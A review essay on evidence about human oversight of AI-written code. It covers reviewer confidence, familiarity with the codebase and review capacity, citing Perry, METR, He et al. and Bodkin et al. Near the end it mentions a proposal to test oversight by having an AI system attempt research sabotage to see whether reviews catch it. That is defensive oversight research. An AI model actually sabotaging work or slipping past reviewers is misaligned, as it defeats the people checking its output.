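Much of the concern about false confidence in code written with AI comes from an experiment with an early assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave five security-related programming tasks to 47 people, most of them undergraduates. Thirty-three had the assistant, 14 did not, and all could search the web.

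| Task | Secure solutions with the assistant | Secure solutions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one directory | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

On the directory task, the assistant often checked that a path began with `/safedir` without resolving the path first. This check is even weaker than the faulty path check for uploaded archives.

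After each task, participants rated how secure they thought their answer was. Participants with the assistant gave higher average ratings than those without it on all five tasks, although their code was less secure on four. Among those who got the encryption task wrong, assistant users rated their answers' security at about 3.5 out of 5, and the others rated theirs at 2.0.

The security difference is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The group without the assistant was so small that each person accounts for seven percentage points in the table. In the analysis that combined all the tasks and controlled for security classes, student status and experience, the assistant's effect fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). Perry and colleagues also report that people with secure answers trusted the assistant less, with a trust rating of 1.0 compared with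 3.53 on the signing task. But only one assistant user signed the message securely, so the 1.0 is apparently one person's rating.

A newer experiment, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), did not find the same effect on confidence. Participants used OAuth, a standard for granting access to accounts, and Java's library for encrypted connections. They knew the researchers would check their code for security. Nobody wrote a fully secure solution, with or without Copilot, but most said they had solved the tasks securely. On the encryption library task, only three people without Copilot and one with it said their code was insecure. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these answers. Programmers may therefore be overconfident about security whether or not they use AI. Because no solution was fully secure, the experiment can't show whether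 people are more confident when they are right.

Improving people's results doesn't necessarily improve their self-assessment either. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* summarises a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which participants scored about three points higher with AI help but overestimated their performance by about four points.

There is some evidence, however, that people can tell when they understand code less well. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small browser game. They compared an agent that edited the code directly with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Agent users did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, and they also reported understanding it less. Across the students, those who reported better understanding also tended to score higher, whereas the struggling students in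 Prather's C++ course overrated their work.

These students knew roughly how well they understood a whole program. A reviewer needs to know which verdicts are likely to be wrong, and someone who judges their overall understanding accurately can still feel sure about a line they have misread.

### What makes people surer

Passing tests, fluent explanations, tidy comments and clear summaries could raise a reviewer's confidence in a wrong patch. Some of these are reasonable cues when a person wrote the patch, because a programmer who can explain a change clearly has usually understood it. But a language model can write an equally clear summary of a change that doesn't work.

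Kaufman and Murali tested comments directly by showing some participants an assertion with no comment and others an assertion with a comment that was exact, too strict, incomplete or wrong. For an assertion that the result contains the elements common to two lists, in order and without repeats, an incomplete comment might leave out "without repeats".

| | No comment | Incomplete comment |
|---|---|---|
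| Average confidence (0 to 5) | 3.99 | 4.25 |
| Judgements that were right | 62.7% | 54.3% |
| Typical time per judgement | 94 s | 112 s |

With incomplete comments, people took longer and felt more confident but were no more accurate. The rise in confidence is small but fairly well supported (p = 0.005). The evidence that incomplete comments reduce accuracy is weaker. Accuracy was significantly lower than with exact comments, but the researchers don't report the drop from 62.7% as significant. Exact comments didn't improve accuracy over no comment. Perhaps an incomplete comment describes a simpler assertion than the real one, and readers find it easy to confirm the simpler one.

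In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), a randomised experiment with three pieces of code, developers saw a score that supposedly measured how easy the code was to understand. The score had a large effect on how easy they rated the code to understand, but no significant effect on how quickly or correctly they answered questions about it. A reassuring "risk score" beside a patch might affect reviewers in the same way, though the experiment didn't involve patches.

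Other experiments measured people's actions or whom they trusted instead of their confidence. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) asked 173 programmers to solve a JavaScript problem alone and then showed them an AI solution with or without comments. Participants adopted more of the AI's code when it had comments, regardless of their expertise, although the researchers had expected a smaller effect on experts. Adopting more of a correct solution is sensible, so this result doesn't show that comments mislead people.

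In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people real code changes, each with an AI's recommendation to accept or reject it. Trust was highest (3.99 out of 5) when the AI gave review comments and explained them beside the relevant lines. But people followed the recommendation most often, 89% of the time, when they saw only the comments. The researchers suggest that detailed explanations gave people more to question. Agreeing with the AI is good judgement only when the AI is right, so these figures don't measure calibration.

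The evidence on summaries and tests is thinner. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) analysed about 80,000 pull requests and found that acceptance was most closely associated with saying what kind of feedback the developer wanted. Developers who do that may also write better code, so the association can't show that a good description makes reviewers more confident.

One of Perry's participants took signing code from the assistant, added a missing import, wrote some tests and submitted the code when it passed. The code was correct but insecure, and the tests had checked only that it worked. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, respondents relied less on test coverage as sufficient evidence when the author was an AI, and 55% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves would be enough for AI changes, compared with 29% for human changes. No experiment seems to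 have measured how passing tests affect reviewers' confidence by showing the same wrong patch with and without them.

### Does experience improve calibration?

Experienced reviewers have had more chances to discover that a confident judgment was wrong, which should improve their calibration. But many wrong approvals are never discovered, so years of apparent success could make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

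The largest recent source on confidence and experience is *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), a survey of researchers who write code. It analysed 527 accounts of a single task done with AI. Less experienced programmers were more confident in the tool than in themselves, while experienced programmers were more confident in themselves. Yet both groups described much the same checks. Just over half of all accounts mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person.

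O'Brien and colleagues found that people's confidence in their evaluation of the AI's output was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. This suggests that people base their certainty partly on general attitudes and not only on what they have checked. But people described their checks in short written accounts, and "I ran it" could mean one run or fifty. The study also did not measure whether the code was right, so the experienced programmers' greater confidence in themselves may have been justified.

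The experiments don't fill this gap. Kaufman and Murali don't report confidence by level of experience. In Iannone's experiment, professionals were more confident than students that the security patches worked, but all the patches did work, so the result doesn't show how confident either group would be in a faulty one. Perry and colleagues found that people with security experience copied less of the assistant's output on the encryption and database tasks, though not on the signing task. This may reflect healthy doubt, but how much people copy doesn't directly measure their confidence.

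There is no good evidence that experts are better calibrated when they judge patches. The popular view that they are only more confident is just as poorly supported.

### Deciding what to recheck

Doubt seems to change what reviewers do, at least by their own account. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 44% of Rahman's respondents said they would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19% for a human-written one. Respondents also gave higher priority to running AI-written changes locally and checking the surrounding code than they did for human-written ones. These habits protect a project only if reviewers feel uncertain about the patches that are wrong.

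Reviewers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment mostly didn't know when they were wrong. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, a team that rechecks the least confident fifth of its verdicts will find about a fifth of its mistakes, as it would by picking verdicts at random. Asking reviewers to flag anything they are unsure about would then do little good.

In the study by Le and colleagues, the professionals who compared patches with the real fixes had a better sense of difficulty. They spent longer on patches for which they answered "I don't know", and slightly longer on patches they disagreed about. Even so, when the researchers asked some of them to recheck a dissenting answer, most who did so changed it. The researchers chose these answers only because they differed from the others, without asking how confident anyone was. If a project can get two independent reviews, disagreement between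 them may therefore be a more useful signal than either reviewer's confidence.

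## Repository records and field trials: familiarity with the codebase

Codebase familiarity means knowledge of a particular project and the files a patch changes, as distinct from general programming skill. A student who has maintained a small library for two years may know its code better than an engineer with 20 years' experience who has just joined the project. Most of the experiments described so far deliberately excluded familiarity by giving all participants code they had never seen. The evidence on it comes mainly from projects' records of who changed and reviewed what, and from a few trials in which developers worked on projects they knew.

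### How researchers measure familiarity

Version-control software such as Git stores each commit with its author's name, so researchers can estimate familiarity without asking anyone. Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, used the following kinds of measures.

| Measure | What researchers count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to the file | How often the reviewer has changed it | The code the reviewer wrote may be long gone |
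| Reviews of the file | How often the reviewer has reviewed changes to it | Approving a change unread counts as a review |
| Ownership share | The fraction of the file's lines that the reviewer wrote | Reformatting a file can make someone its "owner" |
| Coding experience in the project | How many files the reviewer has submitted | The work may concern a distant part of the program |
| Tenure | Months since the reviewer's first contribution | Occasional contributors can have long tenure |

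One refinement gives recent work more weight. If a file has *n* commits, numbered from the oldest, and the reviewer made commits *i*, *j* and *k*, the score is:

weighted recent commits = 2(i + j + k) / (n(n + 1))

Suppose two reviewers each made three of a file's ten commits. If each commit is weighted by its position in the file's history, the reviewer who made the first three scores 2 × 6 / 110, or 0.11, and the one who made the last three scores 2 × 27 / 110, or 0.49. A plain count would rate them as equally familiar with the file. But the weighted score still measures only contact with the code, and people forget or never fully understand code they have touched.

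### What a diff leaves out

Suppose a patch makes a function return an empty list when a customer's record is missing, instead of raising an error. The diff looks sensible and the tests pass. A reviewer who knows the project may remember that the billing code calls this function and relies on the error to stop a payment. The reviewer may also know an unwritten rule, such as never changing a certain file without telling another team, or recall that someone tried the same change two years ago and had to undo it.

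Developers describe real cases of this kind. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), one says that an AI model doesn't know what data will reach the code, or therefore that it should keep a particular line for a "weird case of backwards compatibility". In online discussions analysed for *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), another describes an AI-written change that made middleware (code that handles each request on its way through a program) exit early, skipping most of the permission checks. Reviewers can easily approve an early exit if they don't know what would have run after it.

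A skilled outsider could find much of this by searching for callers and reading old bug reports, but they would need a reason to look. Knowing the codebase doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch a bad fix. Maintainers who knew their projects well merged the 21 regressions that Trail of Bits later found in its patches, and one developer in Becker's study learned from an AI tool about a test function in their own project that they "didn't even know existed".

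### Familiar reviewers and useful comments

Research on ordinary code review provides a baseline from before coding agents. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) summarises a Mozilla survey in which developers agreed almost unanimously that a reviewer's experience affects review quality, and blamed superficial reviews on unfamiliarity with the code. It also cites findings from Microsoft that experience with a file noticeably improves review comments on it.

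The Microsoft researchers examined about 1.5 million comments from five large products. Depending on the product, 65% to 71% of comments by people who had reviewed the file before were useful, compared with 32% to 37% of comments by people reviewing it for the first time. The share of useful comments rose until about the fifth review and then levelled off. In most of the products, new employees' comments also became more useful during their first year, but not much after that.

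A program classified the comments, with an error rate of about 15%. A "useful" comment was mostly one that led the author to change nearby code, so a newcomer's question about how something works tends to count as not useful, while a request for a better variable name counts as useful. The Microsoft figures measure how often reviewers' comments lead to changes, not how many faults reviewers catch.

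Later studies disagree about which kind of familiarity matters. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018) found that experience with the file was associated with more useful comments, but general reviewing experience was not. Turzo and Bosu studied 2,500 comments on Nova, a large open-source cloud project. Contrary to their expectation, they found no significant link between a comment's usefulness and how often the reviewer had reviewed the file or how much of it they had written. The number of files the reviewer had submitted to the project did predict usefulness.

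This result still favours familiarity, but with the whole project rather than the individual file. It is weak evidence against file experience, because the statistical model explained very little of the variation in usefulness. In a second analysis, Turzo and Bosu found that reviewers who had written more of a file were more likely to point out a functional defect than to start a general discussion, and that those with more coding experience in the project raised fewer invalid concerns.

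Even reviewers who know the codebase miss many problems. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) draws on experience at Microsoft to argue that reviews often miss functional problems serious enough to block a change.

### "On Autopilot?" and changes from newcomers

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared pull requests that people made with a coding agent to those people made alone, in the same popular open-source projects over the same period. To measure ownership, they ran `git blame`, which names the last person to change each line, on each project as it stood just before its first AI-assisted pull request. They added up each contributor's share of every file and used the totals to divide contributors into the upper half of owners, the lower half, and those who owned no code.

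The table covers merged pull requests. "No outside comment" means nobody except the author and automated tools left a comment or review. The percentages are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Contributor's ownership | With AI: no outside comment | With AI: average time to close | Without AI: no outside comment | Without AI: average time to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 61% | 1.03 days | 15% | 2.32 days |
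| Lower half | 58% | 0.62 days | 23% | 1.82 days |
| None | 87% | 0.18 days | 23% | 3.68 days |

AI-assisted changes from contributors who owned no code were merged after about four hours on average, usually without comments from anyone else. Projects merged 85% of these contributors' AI-assisted pull requests, compared with 73% of owners'. Among changes made without AI, projects merged 90% of those from owners in the upper half and 78% of those from non-owners.

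Gao and colleagues describe this as the reverse of the usual pattern, in which newcomers' changes get the most scrutiny. The usual pattern does hold for the average number of reviews: changes made without AI averaged 5.5 reviews for non-owners and 5.0 for the upper half of owners. But even without AI, non-owners' changes were more likely than those of the upper half to be merged without any comment, so the reversal is less clear-cut than the description suggests. The abstract's figure of approximately 80% for unreviewed changes from non-owners is also closer to the figure for all AI-assisted merges (79%).

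Careless reviewing is one possible explanation, but there are others. The researchers suggest that people use agents for easy tasks, such as correcting typing errors, which need little discussion. Many contributors may also have merged their own work. The study doesn't analyse who merged the changes, but merges within hours and without comments are consistent with self-merging.

Some of the "non-owners" may know the project very well. Anyone who joined after the first AI-assisted pull request counts as owning nothing, even if they have since written half the program. An owner who works under a second username also counts as a non-owner, because the researchers didn't link accounts. Only 1,797 people made the AI-assisted changes, compared with about 24,000 for the other changes, so a few prolific contributors could strongly affect the averages.

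*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. The paper notes that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked at it.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers don't approve AI code without scrutiny. In Gao's data, fewer than 2% of merged pull requests submitted from an agent's own account lacked a human comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Perhaps a human name on the change reassures reviewers, or perhaps the human contributor is often the person who would have reviewed it. Practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey said that the expertise of whoever prompted the AI mattered more to them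 than conventional signs of authorship, which is hard to reconcile with light scrutiny of genuine newcomers.

*On Autopilot?* measured the submitter's familiarity with the codebase, not the reviewer's, and didn't check whether the merged code was correct. The 87% is therefore the share of changes with no record that a second person had a chance to catch an error. It is unknown how many of those changes contained errors.

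### METR's trial with developers who knew their projects

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers working on their own open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits, and the project had over a million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now far behind the best.

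Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They predicted quite well which tasks would take longer than others (correlations of about 0.6), so they misjudged AI's effect specifically. These results concern speed, and someone who misjudges how long a task took may still know when a patch is wrong.

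The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. On the recorded AI tasks, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's output.

The low acceptance rate doesn't measure how well developers detected errors, because the researchers didn't establish which suggestions were correct. METR's Nate Rush told Rogelberg (2026), in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, that participants spent much of their time making generally useful code "actually fit for the project". Many rejections therefore probably weren't because of errors. The finished pull requests were similar in quality with and without AI, and needed about the same amount of work after review. This suggests developers weren't letting many more problems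 through when they used AI, though the researchers didn't look for subtle ones.

Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of tasks they knew best. Experts have less to gain from help, and may also see more to correct. The trial can't separate these explanations, and it had no group of equally skilled developers who were new to the projects.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

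METR thinks AI probably speeds these developers up now, but it considers the new figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It is now considering other designs, such as shorter, more intensive experiments and tasks that the researchers choose.

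The way people now work may matter more for error detection than the new estimates. Some participants ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, which made their time hard to record. Dividing attention this way may lead people to check each change less carefully, but neither trial measured that.

### Maintainers and patches that pass the tests

METR's other study, in which maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches their projects had already merged, comes closer to measuring detection. Four maintainers of three Python projects also judged 296 AI patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They knew the patches had passed an automated grader but could not run the tests themselves. They gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly fix the bug, it broke other code, or its code was poor.

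METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests, even after adjusting for how strictly they judged human work. Maintainers gave all three reasons for rejecting patches. The most interesting rejections are of patches that didn't fix the bug, because in those cases the maintainers believed they had found a subtly wrong fix.

The maintainers may well have been right, but nobody checked. The study also didn't compare them with reviewers who didn't know the projects, so it can't show that familiarity helped. With one or two maintainers per project, one person's taste can strongly affect the results. The agents were from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate is probably out of date.

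Researchers could learn more from these decisions with fairly little extra work. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests cover the same benchmark, so they could help identify which of the 296 patches were wrong. Researchers could then calculate how often maintainers accept correct and wrong patches. Asking experienced Python programmers from other projects to judge the same patches would show how much familiarity with the codebase improves those judgments.

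### Explaining and checking one's own code

People usually become familiar with code by writing it, and coding agents may weaken that link. In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested this with 69 people (47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers). Each did one programming task with AI and one without, and had up to 75 minutes per task. A language model then wrote questions about the code they had just produced, such as where it calculates a value or why they chose a particular approach. Participants could look at the code while answering.

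| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median completeness of the task (out of 100) | 84 | 35 |
| Median share of questions answered correctly | 87.5% | 100% |

The medians differ by 12.5 points, but the estimated drop is about six points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 10.8) after adjusting for the task, the person and the amount of code. The loss was much larger where AI had helped most. Master's students averaged 55% with AI and 93% without it on one task, which was writing tests from scratch. Years of programming experience did not significantly predict correct answers.

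Martin-Lopez and colleagues call this a loss of code ownership. They use "ownership" to mean the ability to explain one's code, not one's share of lines in `git blame`. Being able to explain code should help people find its faults, but their experiment didn't test that.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 participants write one short Java method by hand and one with a chatbot, without telling them that a test would follow. The researchers then planted small errors in both methods and in a third that the participants had never seen, for example by changing a plus to a minus or shifting a limit by one, and asked the participants to find them.

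On average, participants found 11% more errors in code they had written themselves than in code they had generated, and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task did significantly worse. Only 36% said they understood their own code better, so many may not have noticed the difference. This is the most direct evidence here that writing code helps people find errors in it. However, participants knew there were errors to find, and they reviewed only a single method, with no callers elsewhere in a codebase and no history they could have forgotten.

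### Whether familiarity erodes when agents write the code

If agents write most of a project, its maintainers may gradually lose familiarity with the code. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes several terms for this loss. Comprehension debt is an individual's missing understanding, cognitive debt is a team's, and intent debt is the loss of the goals and reasons behind the code. Intent debt would hurt reviewers most when a patch breaks an unwritten rule, because nobody would remember the rule.

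Reviewers also have more code to keep up with. In a July note on METR's site, Kwa (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Even if much of that code is routine, reviewers need more time or help to know it all as well as they knew the smaller amount.

In *The Substrate Collapse*, Brett Wheeler (2026) argues that the usual measures of familiarity no longer work at all. They assume that people understand the code they wrote. When an agent writes a module and a person merges it, Git may credit the person regardless of how much of the module they understand. Wheeler argues that no adjustment can repair the measures because the record no longer contains the necessary information.

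The truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project, could fall if developers gain less knowledge from AI-written code. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) simulated five levels of AI impact on 24 projects, and 86 of the 120 resulting truck factors fell, typically by two developers. The simulation shows how sensitive the measure is to this assumption, but not how much knowledge real developers have lost.

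Wheeler is right that a merge is now poor evidence of understanding, but goes too far in treating authorship as worthless. Martin-Lopez's participants still answered most questions about their AI-assisted code correctly. However, they answered minutes after finishing it, with the code in front of them, so the result is weak evidence of what they would remember six months later.

The loss of familiarity also seems to depend on how people work. Oertel and colleagues cite a 15-person experiment in which Copilot improved participants' performance on an existing codebase but not their understanding of it. Participants who frequently checked the tool's work understood the code much better. Maintainers may therefore stay more familiar with a project that agents mostly write if they read and test each patch than if they merge whatever passes the tests.

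Wheeler's alternative is to measure understanding directly, for example by asking developers to predict what a program will do with a new input or to say where a given change belongs. Projects could periodically ask reviewers such questions. Wheeler also predicts that projects will have trouble resolving incidents if their truck factor looks safe but their developers understand little of the code. Testing this prediction would require following teams for months or years, whereas the experiments on AI-assisted code described here tested people soon after they wrote it.

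## Company and open-source records: review capacity and volume

Most of the experiments gave each participant a few patches and set aside time to read them. At work, an experienced reviewer may have 20 changes waiting and their own code to write, and their expertise only helps with the patches they read. Company and project records show how many changes reviewers receive, how long those changes wait and how often anyone comments. They rarely show which changes were wrong, so they can suggest whether qualified people had time to find errors, but not how many they found.

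### A company under orders to double its output

The fullest record comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer per month. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written changes.

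The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer about doubled. The changes were also longer.

| | Before the order | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Median length in changed lines | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
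| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers seem to have reached a limit on how much detailed reviewing they could do. Based on the table's percentages, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, since a sound change may need no comment. But with about twice as many silent approvals, on longer changes, reviewers probably read some of them less closely.

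At the worst point in 2025, one change in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first commit to merge or closure. That figure fell in early 2026 because the company let a growing share of changes skip detailed human review, rather than because people reviewed faster. Late in the period, it began passing some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Changes that received a written human comment still took longer than before the increase in volume. The slowest tenth of these had taken more than about 63 hours before the increase. This threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

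AI-labelled changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of reviewers' time. That explanation fits the rest of the record, although the AI-labelled changes may also have been harder to understand.

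Senior people also added to the review queue. After they started using AI, senior engineers submitted about 42% more pull requests, and staff engineers, who rank above them, submitted about 39% more. The company's target rewarded those changes but not time spent reviewing colleagues' work. The larger pool of reviewers may not have had the same expertise. At least a third of the later reviewers had not been reviewing in a typical month before the order, and a headcount doesn't show how well they knew the code.

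He and colleagues checked whether lenient review let more defects through by measuring the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes. That share had fallen slightly, but a subtly wrong fix is reverted only if somebody notices it.

### Review rates in AI research repositories

Open-source projects show a smaller decline in how often people review changes. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged change as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a review within eight weeks.

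People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, much the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. In June 2026, for example, the two rates were 79% and 71%. But the gap disappears when each project's rate is weighted by its number of regular contributors, which makes both June rates 78%.

The likely reason is that the first calculation counts every pull request equally, so a two-person project that merges hundreds of AI changes strongly influences the result. The second gives more weight to projects with more people. Two invented projects show the effect.

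| | Regular contributors | AI changes | Other changes | Share reviewed, for both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large team | 20 | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| Small team | 2 | 100 | 20 | 60% |

Each team reviews AI changes as often as its other changes. In the combined total, however, people reviewed 140 of the 200 AI changes (70%) and 332 of the 420 others (79%), because half of the AI changes came from the team that reviews less. Weighted by contributors, both rates are about 78%. The real gap may likewise come from projects where few people produce a lot of AI code, rather than from reviewers who let AI code through without checking it. The comparison is rough because some AI-written code leaves no trace. Bodkin and colleagues treat the 17% of pull requests in which they found traces as a minimum.

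In early 2024, people reviewed about half of the changes from accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. By June 2026 they reviewed only 20%, while these accounts' share of all merged changes had risen from 5% to 15%. Much of the fall in review came from projects that joined the data later, since the June rate was still 44% in projects active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues did not establish whether the accounts used AI.

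Reviewers also left fewer comments. In early 2024, they left about four per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, they left 1.8 on changes without traces of AI and 1.4 on changes with them. Changes had also grown, so comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.1 by the paper's counts, with or without traces of AI. The per-line figure matters more if the extra lines contain new logic, but the line counts also include generated files that a sensible reviewer might skip.

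Other records suggest that people now check agents' work more often. In a sample of public GitHub projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that over 50% of merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written changes, which was steady at about 14%. But 40% of agent-written changes were examined only by the developer who started the agent, and the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. For error detection, it seems better to count the developer as the author, because someone who misunderstood the bug when writing the prompt is less likely than another person to notice that the patch repeats the misunderstanding.

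### Why comments and delays don't measure detection

Review software records comment counts and waiting times automatically, but neither measures how often reviewers catch wrong fixes. Most review comments are about readability, and a two-day delay can mean that the reviewer spent two days testing carefully or was on holiday.

Bodkin and colleagues discuss two proposals by Chan and colleagues that could help a company learn which errors its reviewers miss. One is to trace known defects back to the human and automated reviews that missed them. This would reveal patterns, such as a team that often misses errors in one part of a program, but it would leave out defects nobody has found. The other is to test oversight directly by having an AI system try to sabotage research and seeing whether anything catches it. A company could adapt this to code review by planting known faults among ordinary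 changes. That would give a real detection rate, but it would add work for reviewers who already have too much.

### What reviewers say about the load

Reviewers' own accounts help explain the records. In *Level Up!*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed 2,590 survey responses from its staff. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. The last column below covers only people who had worked professionally before AI-assisted coding.

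| Experience | Happens at least half the time | More often since AI / less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% / 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% / 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% / 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% / 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% / 26% |

The figures for subtly incorrect code can include only errors that respondents eventually noticed. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way people usually view their email. The team noticed the breakage only after merging the fix. About 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. Those who were struggling may have been more likely to respond, or they may have been too busy to do so.

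About 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI tools now deal with small defects. That division of labour is sensible if the tools are accurate, but many subtly wrong fixes have a good design, and a reviewer thinking about architecture is unlikely to notice that a path check lacks its final slash.

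Reviewers also used to save time by reading a reliable colleague's changes less closely, but that colleague may now barely read the code before submitting it. One interviewee said every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's. Few teams have time for that, and another interviewee complained that rushed authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

People who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because heavy workloads lead people to try it. Most of those asked still felt that it improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviews. Newman and colleagues did not test whether those reviews caught more errors.

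Some reviewers cope by choosing which changes to spend time on. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. About two-thirds wanted tests to pass before they began reviewing an AI-written change, and a similar share put off changes with vague, generic descriptions. Half put off changes that altered behaviour without adding tests.

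These rules save reviewers time on careless submissions, but a subtly wrong fix can satisfy all of them. They help reviewers detect such fixes only if reviewers spend the saved time on the changes that get through.

### Contributors who leave the checking to others

Inexperienced contributors may create more review work because they can now produce changes they are unable to check. Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, examined 22,953 AI-assisted pull requests by 1,719 people on GitHub. They divided these people into two halves by how many commits they had made relative to the age of their account. Compared with the more active half, the less active half's pull requests:

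- contained 2.15 times as many commits and changed 1.47 times as many files
- received 4.52 times as many review comments
- took 5.16 times as long to resolve
- had a 31% lower acceptance rate.

Asdaque and colleagues conclude that these contributors generate more code and shift the work of verifying it onto reviewers. The pattern is plausible, but commit rate is a poor measure of experience. An engineer with 20 years of work on private company code could fall into the "low-experience" half. The most active contributors are also more likely to be maintainers who merge their own work without discussion, which would make everyone else's changes seem to need more review. Finally, the comparison covers only AI-assisted changes, so it can't show that AI widened the gap.

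The researchers read the 15 most heavily discussed feature changes from the less active half. The recurring problems were code that didn't suit the project's build system or follow its conventions. Reviewers had noticed these problems, so the extra comments are evidence of effort, not of missed errors. But a maintainer who spends an hour explaining a project's privacy rules to a newcomer has an hour less to look for a second route to a vulnerability.

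The people best able to do that work may be few. He and colleagues cite research by Xu and colleagues, which found that the added output left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. Maintainers have begun to protect their time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes Afroz and colleagues' study of 294 repositories, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. Some of the contributors turned away may have had correct fixes.

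### Vulnerabilities that Project Glasswing found and projects fixed

Security work needs scarcer skills, and AI now finds possible vulnerabilities faster than specialists can check them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic's early progress report that May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

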